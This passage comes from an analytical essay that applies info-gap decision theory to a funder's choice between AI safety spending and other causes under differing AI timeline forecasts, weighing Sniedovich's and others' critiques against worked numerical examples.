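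The targets themselves are a bigger difficulty. In this example, a funder has a real choice to make only if the target is between 2.33, which the one-third portfolio always meets, and 3.2, which no portfolio can exceed under the starting forecast. The top of this range is only 37% higher than the bottom, and estimates of real cost-effectiveness are much less precise than that. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving raised the factor it uses to convert GiveWell's estimates into its own units by 44%, partly because, in a new sample of its own grants, its estimates were about three times as favourable as GiveWell's. GiveWell calls its own cost-effectiveness figures extremely rough.

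A funder that uses a bar tied to available funding as its target faces another problem, because its ranking of the portfolios can change without any new information about when AI will arrive. If the funder expects more money and lowers $R$ from 2.7 to 2.3, the diversified portfolio's robustness horizon rises from 0.07 to 0.60, and it overtakes the AI-heavy portfolio.

### The innovation dilemma

Ben-Haim uses the term "innovation dilemma" for a choice between a promising but uncertain option and a more modest, better understood one. In his account of risk analysis, the decision-maker facing this dilemma has critical needs that the present arrangement may or may not meet, and the new option looks significantly better but is much more uncertain. According to his lecture notes, two robustness curves cross if and only if there is an innovation dilemma.

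For example, the designer of a metal plate can leave a drilled hole as it is or polish it. Stress builds up around the edge of the hole, so a lower stress factor is better. The unpolished hole should be a perfect circle, with a predicted factor of 2.0, but the drill may leave small blemishes that raise the stress a great deal. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly out of round, so its predicted factor is 2.9. Ben-Haim finds that the robustness curves for the two options cross at a factor of about 3.3. The unpolished hole is more robust if the designer needs a factor below that, and the polished hole is more robust if a higher factor is acceptable.

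The AI-heavy portfolio corresponds to the unpolished hole, since its predicted outcome is better but it loses more when the prediction is wrong. *The Innovation Dilemma* (Ben-Haim, 2017) applies the same idea to a country choosing between defence and civilian spending, and to an army dividing a limited budget between weapons and the intelligence needed to aim them.

But Ben-Haim's innovations are uncertain because they are new and less well understood. In the worked example, the funder understands both portfolios' payoffs equally well, and both depend on the same forecast, but the AI-heavy portfolio is more exposed to errors in it. A real funder would usually have a second reason for caution, because evidence about what AI work achieves is much weaker than evidence about vaccines or bednets. If the analysis included errors in the payoffs, the funder would probably have to lower the target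 further to gain the same robustness from the AI-heavy portfolio, so its curve would be flatter and would cross the diversified portfolio's curve at a higher target.

Ben-Haim does not think the method picks one rational choice, because the order of preference can change with the target. *Info-Gap Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2024), a lecture abstract, describes the resolution of an innovation dilemma as "never unambiguous". A reader of his i2Insights post objected that info-gap analysis seems extremely risk-averse, since it appears to reject any plan that could lead to an unacceptable loss. Ben-Haim replied that cautious decision-makers can aim for a modest result and get high robustness, while those who like risk can aim high and accept low robustness.

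This reply answers the objection, but it also means that the decision depends heavily on the target. Two funders with targets of 2.4 and 2.7 may agree about the forecast, the payoffs and how to measure error, and still choose opposite portfolios. Anyone who wants to know why a funder's info-gap analysis favoured AI work should therefore first ask where the target came from.

Funders who have no target yet can look at the robustness curves before setting one. Troffaes and Gosling note that these curves are useful in elicitation, the process of drawing out what a decision-maker is willing to accept, because they show how much robustness is lost as the target rises. A board might find it hard to say whether 2.3 or 2.7 is good enough, but easier once it knows that the diversified portfolio can withstand almost no forecast error at 2.7.

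The board might choose a target to justify the portfolio it already prefers. Ord gave a related warning in his interview with Wiblin, that broad uncertainty about AI does not permit people to choose whichever timeline is most convenient. Choosing a convenient target would do the same damage and be harder for outsiders to notice, because no future event can show that a target was wrong. A funder could guard against this by writing down the target and the reasons for it before calculating any horizons, or by publishing the target at which its choice would change, which is 2.52 in the example.

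The role of the target is clearest when one option has a known value. In Ben-Haim's simplest case, the decision-maker knows for certain what the existing option is worth. If that value meets the target, staying with the option cannot fail. Otherwise, staying is sure to fail, and the innovation can be no worse. A cause that produces benefits quickly, such as bednets, comes close to this case because its value depends little on when AI arrives. Suppose it is worth 2.4 per unit whatever the arrival date. Giving it the whole budget then meets any target up to 2.4 however wrong the forecast is, but falls short of a target of 2.41 even if the forecast is exactly right.

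A funder should be careful about setting $R$ equal to the value of its best dependable alternative, even though a funding bar encourages this. The alternative would then always be the most robust choice, so the analysis would recommend it even when AI work had a much higher expected value. Setting $R$ above that value at least makes the funder consider how much forecast error it would accept in exchange for doing more good.

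Coefficient Giving's 2026 spending shows how a large funder divides money without such an analysis. Its AI safety funding and its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations are roughly equal. This split differs somewhat from the example's diversified portfolio because much of what GiveWell recommends is direct delivery of health programmes, which produces benefits quickly. One of Coefficient Giving's AI teams plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across possible timelines. The organisation does not claim to have chosen the split between AI and health for its robustness.

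### Opportuneness

Errors in a forecast can also be favourable. To measure opportuneness, the smallest error that could bring a windfall, the decision-maker picks a second, much higher target, $R_w$, which Ben-Haim calls the windfall reward. Under the mixing model the best case for a portfolio puts all the replaced probability on its best period, so the formula mirrors the one for robustness:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{R_w - E}{\max - E}$$

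A low number is better here because it means a small forecast error could produce a windfall. If the funder would regard an expected value of 4 as a windfall, the AI-heavy portfolio could reach it after 17% of the forecast is replaced with early arrival, while the diversified portfolio would need 56%. The one-third portfolio can never reach it, since its expected value is at most 3.67.

With a target of 2.3, the funder has to give up opportuneness to gain robustness, because the diversified portfolio tolerates more unfavourable error but needs much more favourable error to do very well. With a target of 2.7, the AI-heavy portfolio is better on both measures. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between options that are about equally robust. Among the portfolios that always yield at least 2.0, this tie-break selects the equal split, which also has the highest expected value.

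"Windfall" is a misleading word for a funder concerned with AI risk. The AI-heavy portfolio does best if AI arrives early because the example assumes that AI work has the most leverage then, and it would have that leverage partly because the world had done so little to prepare. Each pound would do more good than the funder expected, but in a future that the funder might have spent a great deal to prevent.

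## The objection that the result depends on the starting forecast

The reversal distances and robustness horizons found so far measure how far the truth can be from Ord's forecast before the ranking changes. A funder who started from the LEAP experts' forecast would rank other causes above AI work even before allowing for any error. Critics of info-gap theory think this dependence on the starting forecast is fatal, because Ben-Haim recommends the theory to people who have little reason to trust their estimate.

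### A margin around a guess

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, argued that the method replaces severe uncertainty with one poor estimate and then looks for trouble only in the area around it. (His other main charge, that the theory is the old maximin rule under a new name, is a separate matter.)

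Mathematicians have long used a similar quantity, the radius of stability, which is the largest disturbance that a system can undergo, in the worst direction, while remaining stable. Sniedovich accepts this measure when the starting value is known. His *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* describes a strawberry grower who knows what temperature a greenhouse should have, and sensibly buys the control system that copes with the largest departure from it. Another grower must buy a system before knowing what the next crop will be, and so can only guess the required temperature. A wide margin around that guess is of little use if the crop needs a very different temperature.

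A funder forecasting AI's arrival is closer to the second grower. Ord's 20% chance of arrival by about 2030 is an estimate, and the funder has no known correct value to measure from.

Sniedovich (2012) argued in *Fooled by Local Robustness* that a radius of stability is unsuitable when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast, and nobody can say which possibilities are more likely. Info-gap theory is meant for these conditions.

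Sniedovich's 2007 paper illustrates the problem with two investments whose future values are unknown. The investor needs a return of at least 10 per unit of money. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, the most robust portfolio puts 60% of the money into the first investment and tolerates an error of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the most robust portfolio is an equal split, which tolerates an error of 14.1. When Sniedovich varies the two estimates but keeps their sum at 30, the best share for the first investment ranges from zero to 100%. An investor who considers all these estimates wild guesses has no reason to follow advice based on one of them.

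Sniedovich also proved that possibilities beyond the point of failure have no effect on the result. In the worked example, the transfer model's reversal distance from Ord's forecast is 0.09. One funder might be sure that the forecast is wrong by at most 10 percentage points, while another thinks that any arrival distribution could be right. Both get 0.09, even though the second thinks much larger errors are possible. Sniedovich compares the method to hunting for treasure that could be anywhere in Australia but searching only around Melbourne, because that was the initial guess.

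He accepts that good data can sometimes justify an estimate, but says that the uncertainty is then no longer severe, so info-gap theory cannot assume both.

The philosopher of science Jan Sprenger reached a similar view in *Environmental Risk Analysis* (2012), though he is more sympathetic to the method. He discusses how to save the Sumatran rhino. Scientists recommended captive breeding because it had the highest expected value on their estimates, and the results were disastrous. A later info-gap analysis, co-written by Ben-Haim, found that captive breeding was the best option only if the estimates were nearly right. With larger errors, a new reserve was better. Sprenger considers info-gap analysis an improvement on simply maximising expected value, but warns that it still depends on the quality of the first estimate, which may be grossly mistaken.

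In an earlier draft, which Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) quotes at length, Sprenger asked what justifies building a robustness analysis on a single model's estimate when that model may be highly biased. This concern applies to the funder, since each published forecast reflects its maker's view of how AI progress works. Sprenger also questioned whether the method works for systems such as the climate, where the acceptable cases can form an irregular region. The funder does not have this problem, because a portfolio's expected value changes in proportion to the probabilities, so the acceptable forecasts all lie on one side of a straight boundary.

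### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim argues that the analysis is not local, because the sets in an info-gap model usually expand without limit and the analyst never has to assume that the truth lies near the estimate. He is right about the sets, but the calculation of a robustness horizon still stops at the first failure. With a target of 2.3, the AI-heavy portfolio has a horizon of 0.42 from Ord's forecast under the mixing model, and its value at more distant forecasts does not affect that figure. At Kokotajlo's forecast, 0.52 away on the same scale, the portfolio is worth 5.14, far more than Ord's forecast implies. At the LEAP experts' forecast, 0.75 away, it is worth only 1.81.

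Sniedovich's strongest images, however, assume a range of possibilities so large that any safe area is tiny beside it. The range of arrival distributions is not like this, because the mixing model already contains all of them at $h = 1$. A result with a horizon of 1 therefore holds for every forecast, whichever one the analysis started from. The diversified portfolio has a horizon of 1 for a target of 2.0, so the objection that the result is only local does not apply to it.

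For horizons below 1, the limit on the range helps much less, because a horizon still has no probability attached. The truth could easily be more likely to lie 0.6 away from Ord's forecast than 0.1 away, and a funder who trusts the LEAP panel more than Ord would think it is.

Ben-Haim answered *Fooled by Local Robustness* in the same issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. He wrote that small robustness justifies confidence in a decision only near the starting model, while large robustness justifies it over a wide area. On this account, the method is not local in itself, although some of its results are. Sniedovich restated the objection in a working paper, *Risk Analysis 101*.

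Their dispute does not affect the ranking of causes based on Ord's forecast. A reversal distance of 9 percentage points is small compared with recent revisions to AI forecasts, so under Ben-Haim's own rule the funder should not rely on the ranking. The analysis is dangerous when it finds a large horizon around a bad estimate, because it then gives the funder unjustified confidence.

Ben-Haim's other defence is that the analysis does not assume the estimate is correct and only measures how much error a choice can tolerate. That measure is useful only to someone with some idea of how wrong the estimate is likely to be. If a funder learns that one portfolio tolerates an error of 0.42 and another 0.60, but knows nothing about the likely size of the error, they cannot tell whether either margin is large enough. Ben-Haim accepts that deciding how much robustness is enough requires a value judgement.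 It also requires a judgement about the facts, since a margin that is ample for one forecaster may be too small for another with a worse record.

Some users of info-gap theory have tried to connect robustness to likelihood by assuming that values become less likely further from the estimate. Sniedovich replies that this assumption is too weak. A bell curve centred on the estimate satisfies it, but the curve can be so wide that the truth is probably far from the centre. Likewise, Ord's forecast might be the best single guess and still probably be off by more than 9 points.

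Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed the theory's use in ecology and raised similar concerns about its sensitivity to initial estimates, its localised analysis, arbitrary choices in the model of error, and the ad hoc use of plausibility. In a passage that *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013) reproduces, they say appeals to plausibility contradict the theory's core premise.

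A funder can accept this criticism and still use the calculation. The contradiction arises only for someone who claims to know nothing about which errors are likely. The funder does know something, because forecasters have publicly revised their forecasts and disagree with each other by measurable amounts. Sniedovich considers only good estimates and wild guesses, but a forecast like Ord's contains real information and could still be wrong by 30 points. The funder can first calculate the tolerable error, then openly use the outside evidence to judge whether a larger error is likely. This means giving up the claim that the method needs no likelihoods, which seems a small loss.

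Ben-Haim concedes that changing the best guess usually changes the decision. How much it changes depends on the problem, so this is best tested on the example.

### The same analysis from three forecasts

The table repeats the worked example starting from each of the three forecasts, with the same largely invented payoffs. The forecasts give the three periods probabilities of (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) for Ord, (0.50, 0.26, 0.24) for Kokotajlo and (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) for the LEAP experts. The horizons use the mixing model.

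| Result | Ord | Kokotajlo | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading cause | AI work, by 0.90 | AI work, by 3.78 | Other causes, by 1.05 |
| Reversal distance, transfer | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.105 |
| Reversal distance, mixing | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| AI-heavy, expected value | 3.11 | 5.14 | 1.81 |
| Diversified, expected value | 2.75 | 3.63 | 2.23 |
| AI-heavy, horizon at $R = 2.3$ | 0.42 | 0.72 | Already failing |
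| Diversified, horizon at $R = 2.3$ | 0.60 | 0.82 | Already failing |
| AI-heavy, horizon at $R = 2.7$ | 0.21 | 0.62 | Already failing |
| Diversified, horizon at $R = 2.7$ | 0.07 | 0.57 | Already failing |

The objection succeeds against the ranking of causes. AI work leads under two of the forecasts and trails under the third, and analysis around any one forecast cannot settle which of the three to start from.

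The reversal distance does give some warning of this, because any forecast that ranks the causes the other way must be at least that far away. On the transfer scale, Ord's forecast is 0.30 from each of the other two, more than three times its reversal distance. A funder who started with Ord's forecast and measured its distance from the others would see that the ranking was insecure. The distance does not show which way the forecasts differ, however. Kokotajlo's forecast is as far from Ord's as the LEAP experts' is, but it makes AI work's lead four times as large.

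Starting from Kokotajlo's forecast is riskier. Its reversal distance of 0.38 is greater than its distance to Ord's forecast, so a funder who compared only those two could conclude that AI work's lead was safe. But the LEAP experts' forecast, which is 0.56 away, puts other causes ahead. The funder can avoid this false confidence, which Sniedovich warns about, by looking at a wider range of forecasts.

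The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters use different thresholds. If the funder replaces the panel's 20% with the 35% implied by the panel's answers about AI's impact on civilisation, and keeps the ratio between the first two periods the same, the lead of other causes falls from 1.05 to about 0.34. An error of 3 or 4 percentage points could then reverse that lead.

Other causes stay ahead however the funder splits the panel's 20% between the first two periods, except that the two causes tie if the funder assigns all of it to arrival by about 2030.

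Sprenger complained in a draft that info-gap authors often choose a measure of error without discussing the choice, even though it is likely to affect the outcome. In the table, the choice of model changes which forecast a funder would judge to give the more trustworthy ranking. Under the transfer model, the LEAP experts' ranking is slightly more secure than Ord's, with a reversal distance of 0.105 against 0.09. Under the mixing model, Ord's ranking appears nearly three times as secure, at 0.31 against 0.12. Ord's ranking is threatened by replacing part of his forecast with late arrival, where AI work trails by only 2. A much smaller replacement is enough to reverse the LEAP ranking, because the threat there is early arrival, where AI work leads by 8.

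The choice between the two portfolios depends less on the starting forecast. With a target of 2.3, the diversified portfolio is more robust whether the analysis starts from Ord's forecast or Kokotajlo's. When it starts from the LEAP experts' forecast, both portfolios miss the target, the diversified one by less than 0.1 and the AI-heavy one by about 0.5. With a target of 2.7, the AI-heavy portfolio is more robust starting from Ord's or Kokotajlo's forecast, and both portfolios again miss the target starting from the LEAP experts' forecast.

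This agreement between Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts follows from the payoffs. The robustness curves of the two portfolios cross at a forecast under which both causes have the same value. Any such forecast satisfies $10p_1 + 3p_2 = 2$, and substituting this into the value of other causes gives

$$p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 = 2.6 - 0.4p_2$$

Under this condition, the probability of the middle period is at most two thirds. The crossing therefore lies at a target between 2.33 and 2.60 for every starting forecast that puts AI work ahead, under both the mixing and the transfer model. Under mixing, it is 2.52 for Ord's forecast and 2.56 for Kokotajlo's. For a funder with a target of 2.3 or 2.7, the choice between these two forecasts doesn't change which portfolio is more robust, but it greatly changes how robust that portfolio is.

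The disagreement returns if the funder can choose any split of the budget. With a target of 2.7, the most robust choice starting from either Ord's or Kokotajlo's forecast is to spend everything on AI work. Starting from the LEAP experts' forecast, it is to spend nothing on AI work, which gives an expected value of 2.75 and a horizon of only 0.03. In Sniedovich's example of two investments, the best share also went from zero to 100% as the estimates changed.

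### Several starting forecasts

An obvious remedy is to repeat the analysis from more than one forecast, as in the table. Similarly, long-term planners of water systems increasingly use several plausible scenarios instead of a single prediction, as McPhail, Maier and colleagues note in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*.

Sniedovich does not think that using several estimates answers the objection. The analyst must first choose estimates that represent the whole range of possibilities and then choose between the decisions they lead to, and info-gap theory has no rule for either choice. If the best directions under four estimates are north, south, east and west, a traveller still does not know which way to go.

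Sprenger's discussion of climate policy suggests one answer. He argues that when models compete, a cautious decision-maker should look for conclusions on which structurally different models agree. The models used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave widely varying estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, but they agreed that warming of less than 1.5°C was very unlikely. Their agreement made this conclusion more credible than any one model could have.

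By this standard, a funder with a target of 2.3 has good reason to prefer the diversified portfolio to the AI-heavy one, because it does better whichever of the three forecasts the analysis starts from. At a target of 2.7, the forecasts disagree. Reaching that target requires spending at least 44% of the budget on AI work under Ord's forecast, but no more than about 5% under the LEAP experts' forecast. The funder then has to lower the target or decide which forecast to believe.

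Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence when they rely on the same data, as several did with METR's measurements. The three forecasts in the example are more varied, since one comes from a survey of a large panel and another from people who build detailed models of AI research. But three is a very small number, and the funder cannot know whether these forecasts span the range of reasonable opinion.

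### A broader forecast

The funder could instead combine the three forecasts. An equal blend gives probabilities of about (0.25, 0.24, 0.51). AI work leads by 1.21 under this forecast, and the transfer model's reversal distance is 0.12.

This blend is close to Ord's forecast, 0.06 away on the transfer scale, because Kokotajlo's early dates and the panel's late ones largely cancel out. The LEAP experts' forecast is still 0.29 from the blend, more than twice the reversal distance. Blending slightly improves the starting point but gives the funder little extra protection if that starting point is wrong.

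Blending forecasts also makes the ranking depend on the weight given to each one, and people who disagree about AI timelines will probably disagree about the weights too. If the funder blends only Ord's forecast with the LEAP experts', other causes take the lead once the experts' forecast has more than 46% of the weight. If the funder uses Kokotajlo's forecast instead of Ord's, that threshold rises to 78%.

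Sprenger thinks averaging models is better than relying on the best guess but less cautious than a full robustness analysis. An average can hide that a decision would go badly wrong under one of the models. For example, the AI-heavy portfolio has an expected value of 3.35 under the equal blend, above a target of 2.7, but only 1.81 if the LEAP experts are right.

Even so, a funder who blends forecasts must write down how much weight each source receives. This makes it harder to choose a convenient forecast without noticing than it would be with a single forecaster's distribution.

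### A set of forecasts as the centre

A more cautious funder could begin with all three forecasts and refuse to choose between them. The info-gap model would then contain three forecasts at $h = 0$, instead of one, and would widen around them all. Under the mixing model, a portfolio's worst-case value becomes

$$(1-h) \times (\text{lowest expected value among the forecasts}) + h \min$$

where $\min$ is still the portfolio's payoff in its worst period. Adding every blend of the three forecasts to the centre would change nothing, because the expected value under a blend always lies between the values under its components.

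A portfolio's robustness horizon is now the smallest of its three horizons. For a target of 2.3, the AI-heavy and diversified portfolios both have a horizon of zero, because they miss the target under the LEAP experts' forecast. The reversal distance for the ranking of causes is also zero, because the central forecasts already give different rankings. This is perhaps the most accurate description of the funder's position, but it does little to help the funder choose a cause.

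Using all three forecasts together is more helpful for choosing a portfolio. With 23% of the budget on AI work, the expected value is at least 2.51 under every forecast, and no other split has as high a minimum. This portfolio still meets a target of 2.4 if 39% of whichever forecast is worst for it is replaced. The portfolio with one third on AI work was the most robust choice for this target under Ord's forecast and the mixing model, but its expected value under the LEAP experts' forecast is exactly 2.40, which leaves no margin for error.

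The weakness of this remedy is that one extreme forecast can control the result. Removing Kokotajlo's forecast from the set leaves the best split at 23%. Removing the LEAP experts' forecast raises it to 100%, because AI work leads under both remaining forecasts and its value never falls below 3.2. The funder no longer has to choose the best forecast, but must still decide which ones are credible enough to include. A forecaster with very late dates and a poor record would have at least as much influence as the LEAP panel does here.

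### Checking every forecast

Sniedovich's more radical suggestion is to check how each decision performs at points spread across the whole range of possibilities, instead of varying the estimate and measuring robustness around each version. This is easy in the example because only three probabilities matter. Every possible forecast is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one of the three periods.

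AI work leads in 87% of the triangle's area and other causes in 13%. With a target of 2.3, the AI-heavy portfolio fails in about 10% of the area and the diversified portfolio in 6%. With a target of 2.7, they fail in 19% and 29% respectively. So at each target, the preferred portfolio is the one the mixing model favours from Ord's forecast, though the preference changes at a target of about 2.44 instead of 2.52.

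For this pair of portfolios, a global check supports the local analysis. But the percentages are not probabilities either, and they depend on an implicit starting forecast. The average of all the points in the triangle gives each period a probability of one third, which makes arrival by about 2030 considerably more likely than Ord thinks. This average depends on how the funder divides the dates. If the funder splits "later or never" into two periods with the same payoffs, nothing about AI or the causes changes, but the average chance of early arrival falls to one quarter and the share of forecasts that put other causes ahead rises from 13% to 28%.

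Counting every forecast equally avoids choosing a forecaster, but it means adopting an arbitrary view that no forecaster holds. Ben-Haim, writing in another context, calls it a common error to think that spreading probability evenly expresses the greatest possible uncertainty.

### A portfolio that needs no forecast

A funder whose target is 2.33 or lower can meet it with the one-third portfolio without using a forecast from Ord, Kokotajlo or the LEAP panel, so Sniedovich's objection does not apply. The guarantee still depends on the payoffs, which would be very uncertain for a real funder.

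How much expected value a funder gives up for the one-third portfolio's guarantee depends on which forecaster is right. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, the portfolio has an expected value of 3.00, which is 2.14 less than the AI-heavy portfolio. Under Ord's forecast, it is worth 0.51 less. Under the LEAP experts' forecast, it is worth 2.40, which is about 0.60 more than the AI-heavy portfolio. A funder can get the guarantee without a forecast, but needs some view of the forecasts to judge whether it is worth the possible loss.

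## Whether robustness is a good reason to choose a portfolio

A robustness horizon measures how much forecast error a portfolio can withstand, but it doesn't explain why a funder should prefer the portfolio that withstands more. The usual advice is to choose the portfolio with the highest expected value. If the funder gives equal weight to the forecasts from Ord, Kokotajlo and the LEAP experts, the expected value of AI work exceeds that of other causes by 1.21 per unit of spending. With constant returns, a funder following the usual advice would spend the whole budget on AI work.

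An impartial funder, who counts every unit of good equally, has a reason to follow this advice. Falling one unit short of the planned good matters exactly as much as exceeding it by one unit, so the bet that does more good on average is better. The philosopher John Broome argues similarly about climate policy, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe in *Tough enough?* (2022). Broome accepts that the evidence does not settle the probabilities, but would make a best guess and maximise expected value.

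Mogensen and Thorstad trace the interest in robustness to a worry that this approach may pick an option that looks best under one guess but is poor, or even catastrophic, under other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. Spending everything on AI work has an expected value of 3.47 under the equal blend of forecasts but only 1.70 under the LEAP experts' forecast, where spending nothing on it would yield 2.75. A funder who made the opposite mistake would lose more, giving up 3.78 by avoiding AI work if Kokotajlo is right.

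### What the rules recommend

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, regardless of probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it in the 1940s for decisions under severe uncertainty. Sniedovich illustrates it with sealed envelopes. One holds 201 or 202 dollars, and another holds either 2 dollars or one of several far larger sums, including 4 million. Under maximin, the first envelope is the better choice. In the worked example, the maximin choice is to put one third of the budget on AI work, because no other split guarantees as much as 2.33.

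Info-gap analysis can give the same result as either rule, depending on the target. The table uses the equal blend as the starting forecast and the mixing model as the measure of error.

| Rule | Share on AI work | Expected value under the blend | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | All | 3.47 | 1.00 |
| Maximin | One third | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Info-gap, target of 2.4 | One third | 2.67 | 2.33 |
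| Info-gap, target of 2.7 | All | 3.47 | 1.00 |

The info-gap recommendation switches at a target of about 2.54. Minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, would put 80% of the portfolio into AI work. A rule that maximises the lowest expected value among the three forecasts would put 23% there.

### Whether info-gap is maximin under another name

Ben-Haim's books present info-gap theory as radically different from earlier theories of decision. Sniedovich argues that it is a special case of the most famous of them, and proves this by rewriting the robustness calculation as a game. The funder names a portfolio $q$ and a horizon $h$. An imaginary opponent then picks the worst arrival distribution $p$ within that horizon. If the portfolio still meets the target $R$, the funder scores $h$, and otherwise the funder scores zero:

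$$\max_{q,\,h}\ \min_{p \in U(h)}\ h \times \mathbf{1}[V(q,p) \ge R]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Suppose the funder starts from Ord's forecast with a target of 2.3. If the funder names the AI-heavy portfolio and a horizon of 0.4, the score is 0.4. If the funder names 0.5 instead, the score is 0, because the opponent can find a forecast within that distance under which the portfolio fails. The best score for each portfolio is its robustness horizon, which is 0.42 for the AI-heavy portfolio and 0.60 for the diversified one. A funder who maximises the score therefore makes the same choice as one who maximises robustness.

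Ben-Haim accepts that each method can model the other. An economist observing a robust choice can always explain it as maximin by assuming the chooser believed in a suitable size of error. But the chooser cannot adjust a belief to fit the answer. Suppose a funder believes that up to half of Ord's forecast could be wrong and needs an expected value of 2.7. In the worst case the diversified portfolio is worth 2.38 and the AI-heavy one 2.16, so maximin favours the diversified portfolio. But neither figure reaches 2.7, and the AI-heavy portfolio meets that target over a wider range of error. Ben-Haim would therefore choose the AI-heavy portfolio, even though he and the maximin user agree about the possible error.

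Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, which undermines the claim that the theory is radically new. But the two rules can still give different advice, because the score in the rewritten game is a size of error, whereas ordinary maximin compares amounts of good. In the example, ordinary maximin recommends the one-third portfolio to every funder, whatever the target.

Ben-Haim suggests that people choose between the methods by asking whether they know more about how large the error could be or about what result they need. An engineer often knows the required result. A funder working on AI may know more about the error, because forecasters have published their revisions and disagreements, while nobody has published a target that covers AI work. By Ben-Haim's test, such a funder has some reason to pick a plausible size of error and compare worst cases.

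The two methods often choose the same portfolio. Troffaes and Gosling proved that an info-gap choice is the same as the choice with the best worst-case expected value at a given horizon if two conditions hold. The best achievable worst case at that horizon must exactly equal the target, and it must fall as soon as the horizon grows. Unlike Sniedovich's proof, theirs leaves the payoffs unchanged. Starting from Ord's forecast, the best achievable worst case at a horizon of 0.75 is 2.4, and the one-third portfolio achieves it. A funder who requires 2.4 and a funder who fears an error of 0.75 should therefore both choose that portfolio.

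The conditions are mild but do not always hold. If the worst-case loss jumps at some horizon, info-gap analysis can rate two options as equally robust even though one has a smaller worst-case loss at every horizon. If the loss stays flat over a range of horizons, the worst-case rule can rate two options as equal even though one would remain safe up to a much larger horizon. Troffaes and Gosling think that any reasonable person would agree with the worst-case rule in the first example and with info-gap in the second.

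They also showed that every info-gap choice is "maximal" if the worst case keeps getting worse as the horizon grows. In imprecise probability, which represents beliefs by a set of distributions instead of one, an option is maximal if no alternative does better under every distribution in the set. In their study of imported herds, the info-gap choice was to test 10 animals, but testing any number from 1 to 10 was maximal at the same horizon, so maximality ruled out testing none and testing more than 10.

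The theorem guarantees that info-gap analysis will not choose a dominated portfolio, but this rules out much less for the funder. Once the mixing horizon around Ord's forecast passes 0.31, the set includes some forecasts that favour AI work and others that favour other causes. No split of the budget then beats another under all of them, so every split is maximal, from spending nothing on AI work to spending everything on it, and the theorem excludes none of them.

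### Whether robustness hides a probability

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robustness appeals to people only because they implicitly treat it as a probability. They study Robust Decision Making (RDM), not info-gap theory. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed RDM, which runs a computer model under many plausible futures and looks for strategies that do reasonably well in most of them. One RDM study compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mixture of the two across 1,611 combinations of assumptions.

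An analyst who says that a strategy does well under "most" of the plausible probability distributions needs a way to measure the size of a set of distributions. Such a measure closely resembles a second layer of probability, about which distribution is right. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that two such layers can be combined into one. If the funder thinks the three forecasts are equally likely to be right, the funder's probability of arrival by about 2030 must be (0.20 + 0.50 + 0.05)/3 = 0.25. Anyone who can assign probabilities to the forecasts therefore already has a single forecast, and can go back to maximising expected value.

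Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply based on imprecise probability. The evidence may support the whole set of distributions, with no single member being correct. A measure of the set's parts would then not give the probability that each part contains the correct distribution, because there would be no correct distribution. They are unsure how persuasive this is. Supporters of RDM often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails if the analyst counts possible futures instead of distributions, since exactly one future will happen.

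The objection only partly applies to info-gap analysis, because the method measures the distance to the nearest failure instead of counting forecasts. In *Uncertainty, Probability and Robust Preferences* (2016), Ben-Haim argues that good reasoning about uncertainty need not start from probabilities, which require more information than people have in new or rapidly changing situations.

But a funder needs a reason to care about distance, and the obvious reason is that larger errors are less likely. The reply from imprecise probability is also hard to use here. If a forecast's error is its distance from what a much better-informed forecaster would say, then the error is a definite quantity. The funder can assign probabilities to it, however rough, so Savage's argument applies. The remaining objection is that, in practice, any weights the funder gave the forecasts would be nearly arbitrary.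 This is fair, but it more clearly supports checking how much the decision changes with the weights than maximising robustness.

### When more robustness means a better chance of success

Ben-Haim gives people who do think in probabilities a different reason to choose the more robust option. Under certain conditions, it is also the option more likely to meet the target, so a decision-maker can maximise the chance of success without knowing what that chance is. *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) sets out these "proxy theorems". A longer version, *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2016), works through more examples.

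One example is an animal that must find enough food to survive the night. It knows what its present site yields, and another site probably yields more but might yield much less. If the animal needs less than the present site would provide, staying longer is more robust. Staying longer also makes survival more likely, because any yield at the new site that would save an animal that moved early would also save one that moved late. If the animal needs more than the present site can provide, moving earlier is more robust and makes survival more likely.

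The simplest version of the theorem requires that all the uncertainty can be expressed as one number, such as the yield of the new site, and that a higher value always helps or always hurts. It also requires that neither the info-gap model nor the true probabilities depend on the decision. A more general version allows them to depend on it if they are "coherent", meaning roughly that the info-gap model changes between decisions in a way that matches the changes in the true probabilities. Ben-Haim says these conditions need not hold in practice.

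They do hold for the funder if the only possible error in Ord's forecast is that all the waiting times are off by the same factor. That factor is a single number, and a longer wait lowers the expected value of every portfolio with more than a third on AI work. With a target of 2.3 and the lognormal curve fitted to Ord's forecast, the AI-heavy portfolio succeeds unless waits are more than about 57% longer than forecast, and the diversified one succeeds unless they are more than about 96% longer. The diversified portfolio succeeds whenever the AI-heavy one does, so it is at least as likely to succeed.

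With three arrival periods and no restriction on the error, two probabilities can vary independently, so the simple theorem no longer applies. Ben-Haim would often treat the portfolio's expected value as the single uncertain number instead. The range and probabilities of that number then depend on the portfolio, so the funder needs coherence, which is hard to check without knowing the probabilities. Ben-Haim suggests that competition and trial and error favour people whose info-gap models happen to be coherent. That kind of selection depends on repeated trials, such as animals' daily foraging, whereas transformative AI will arrive at most once.

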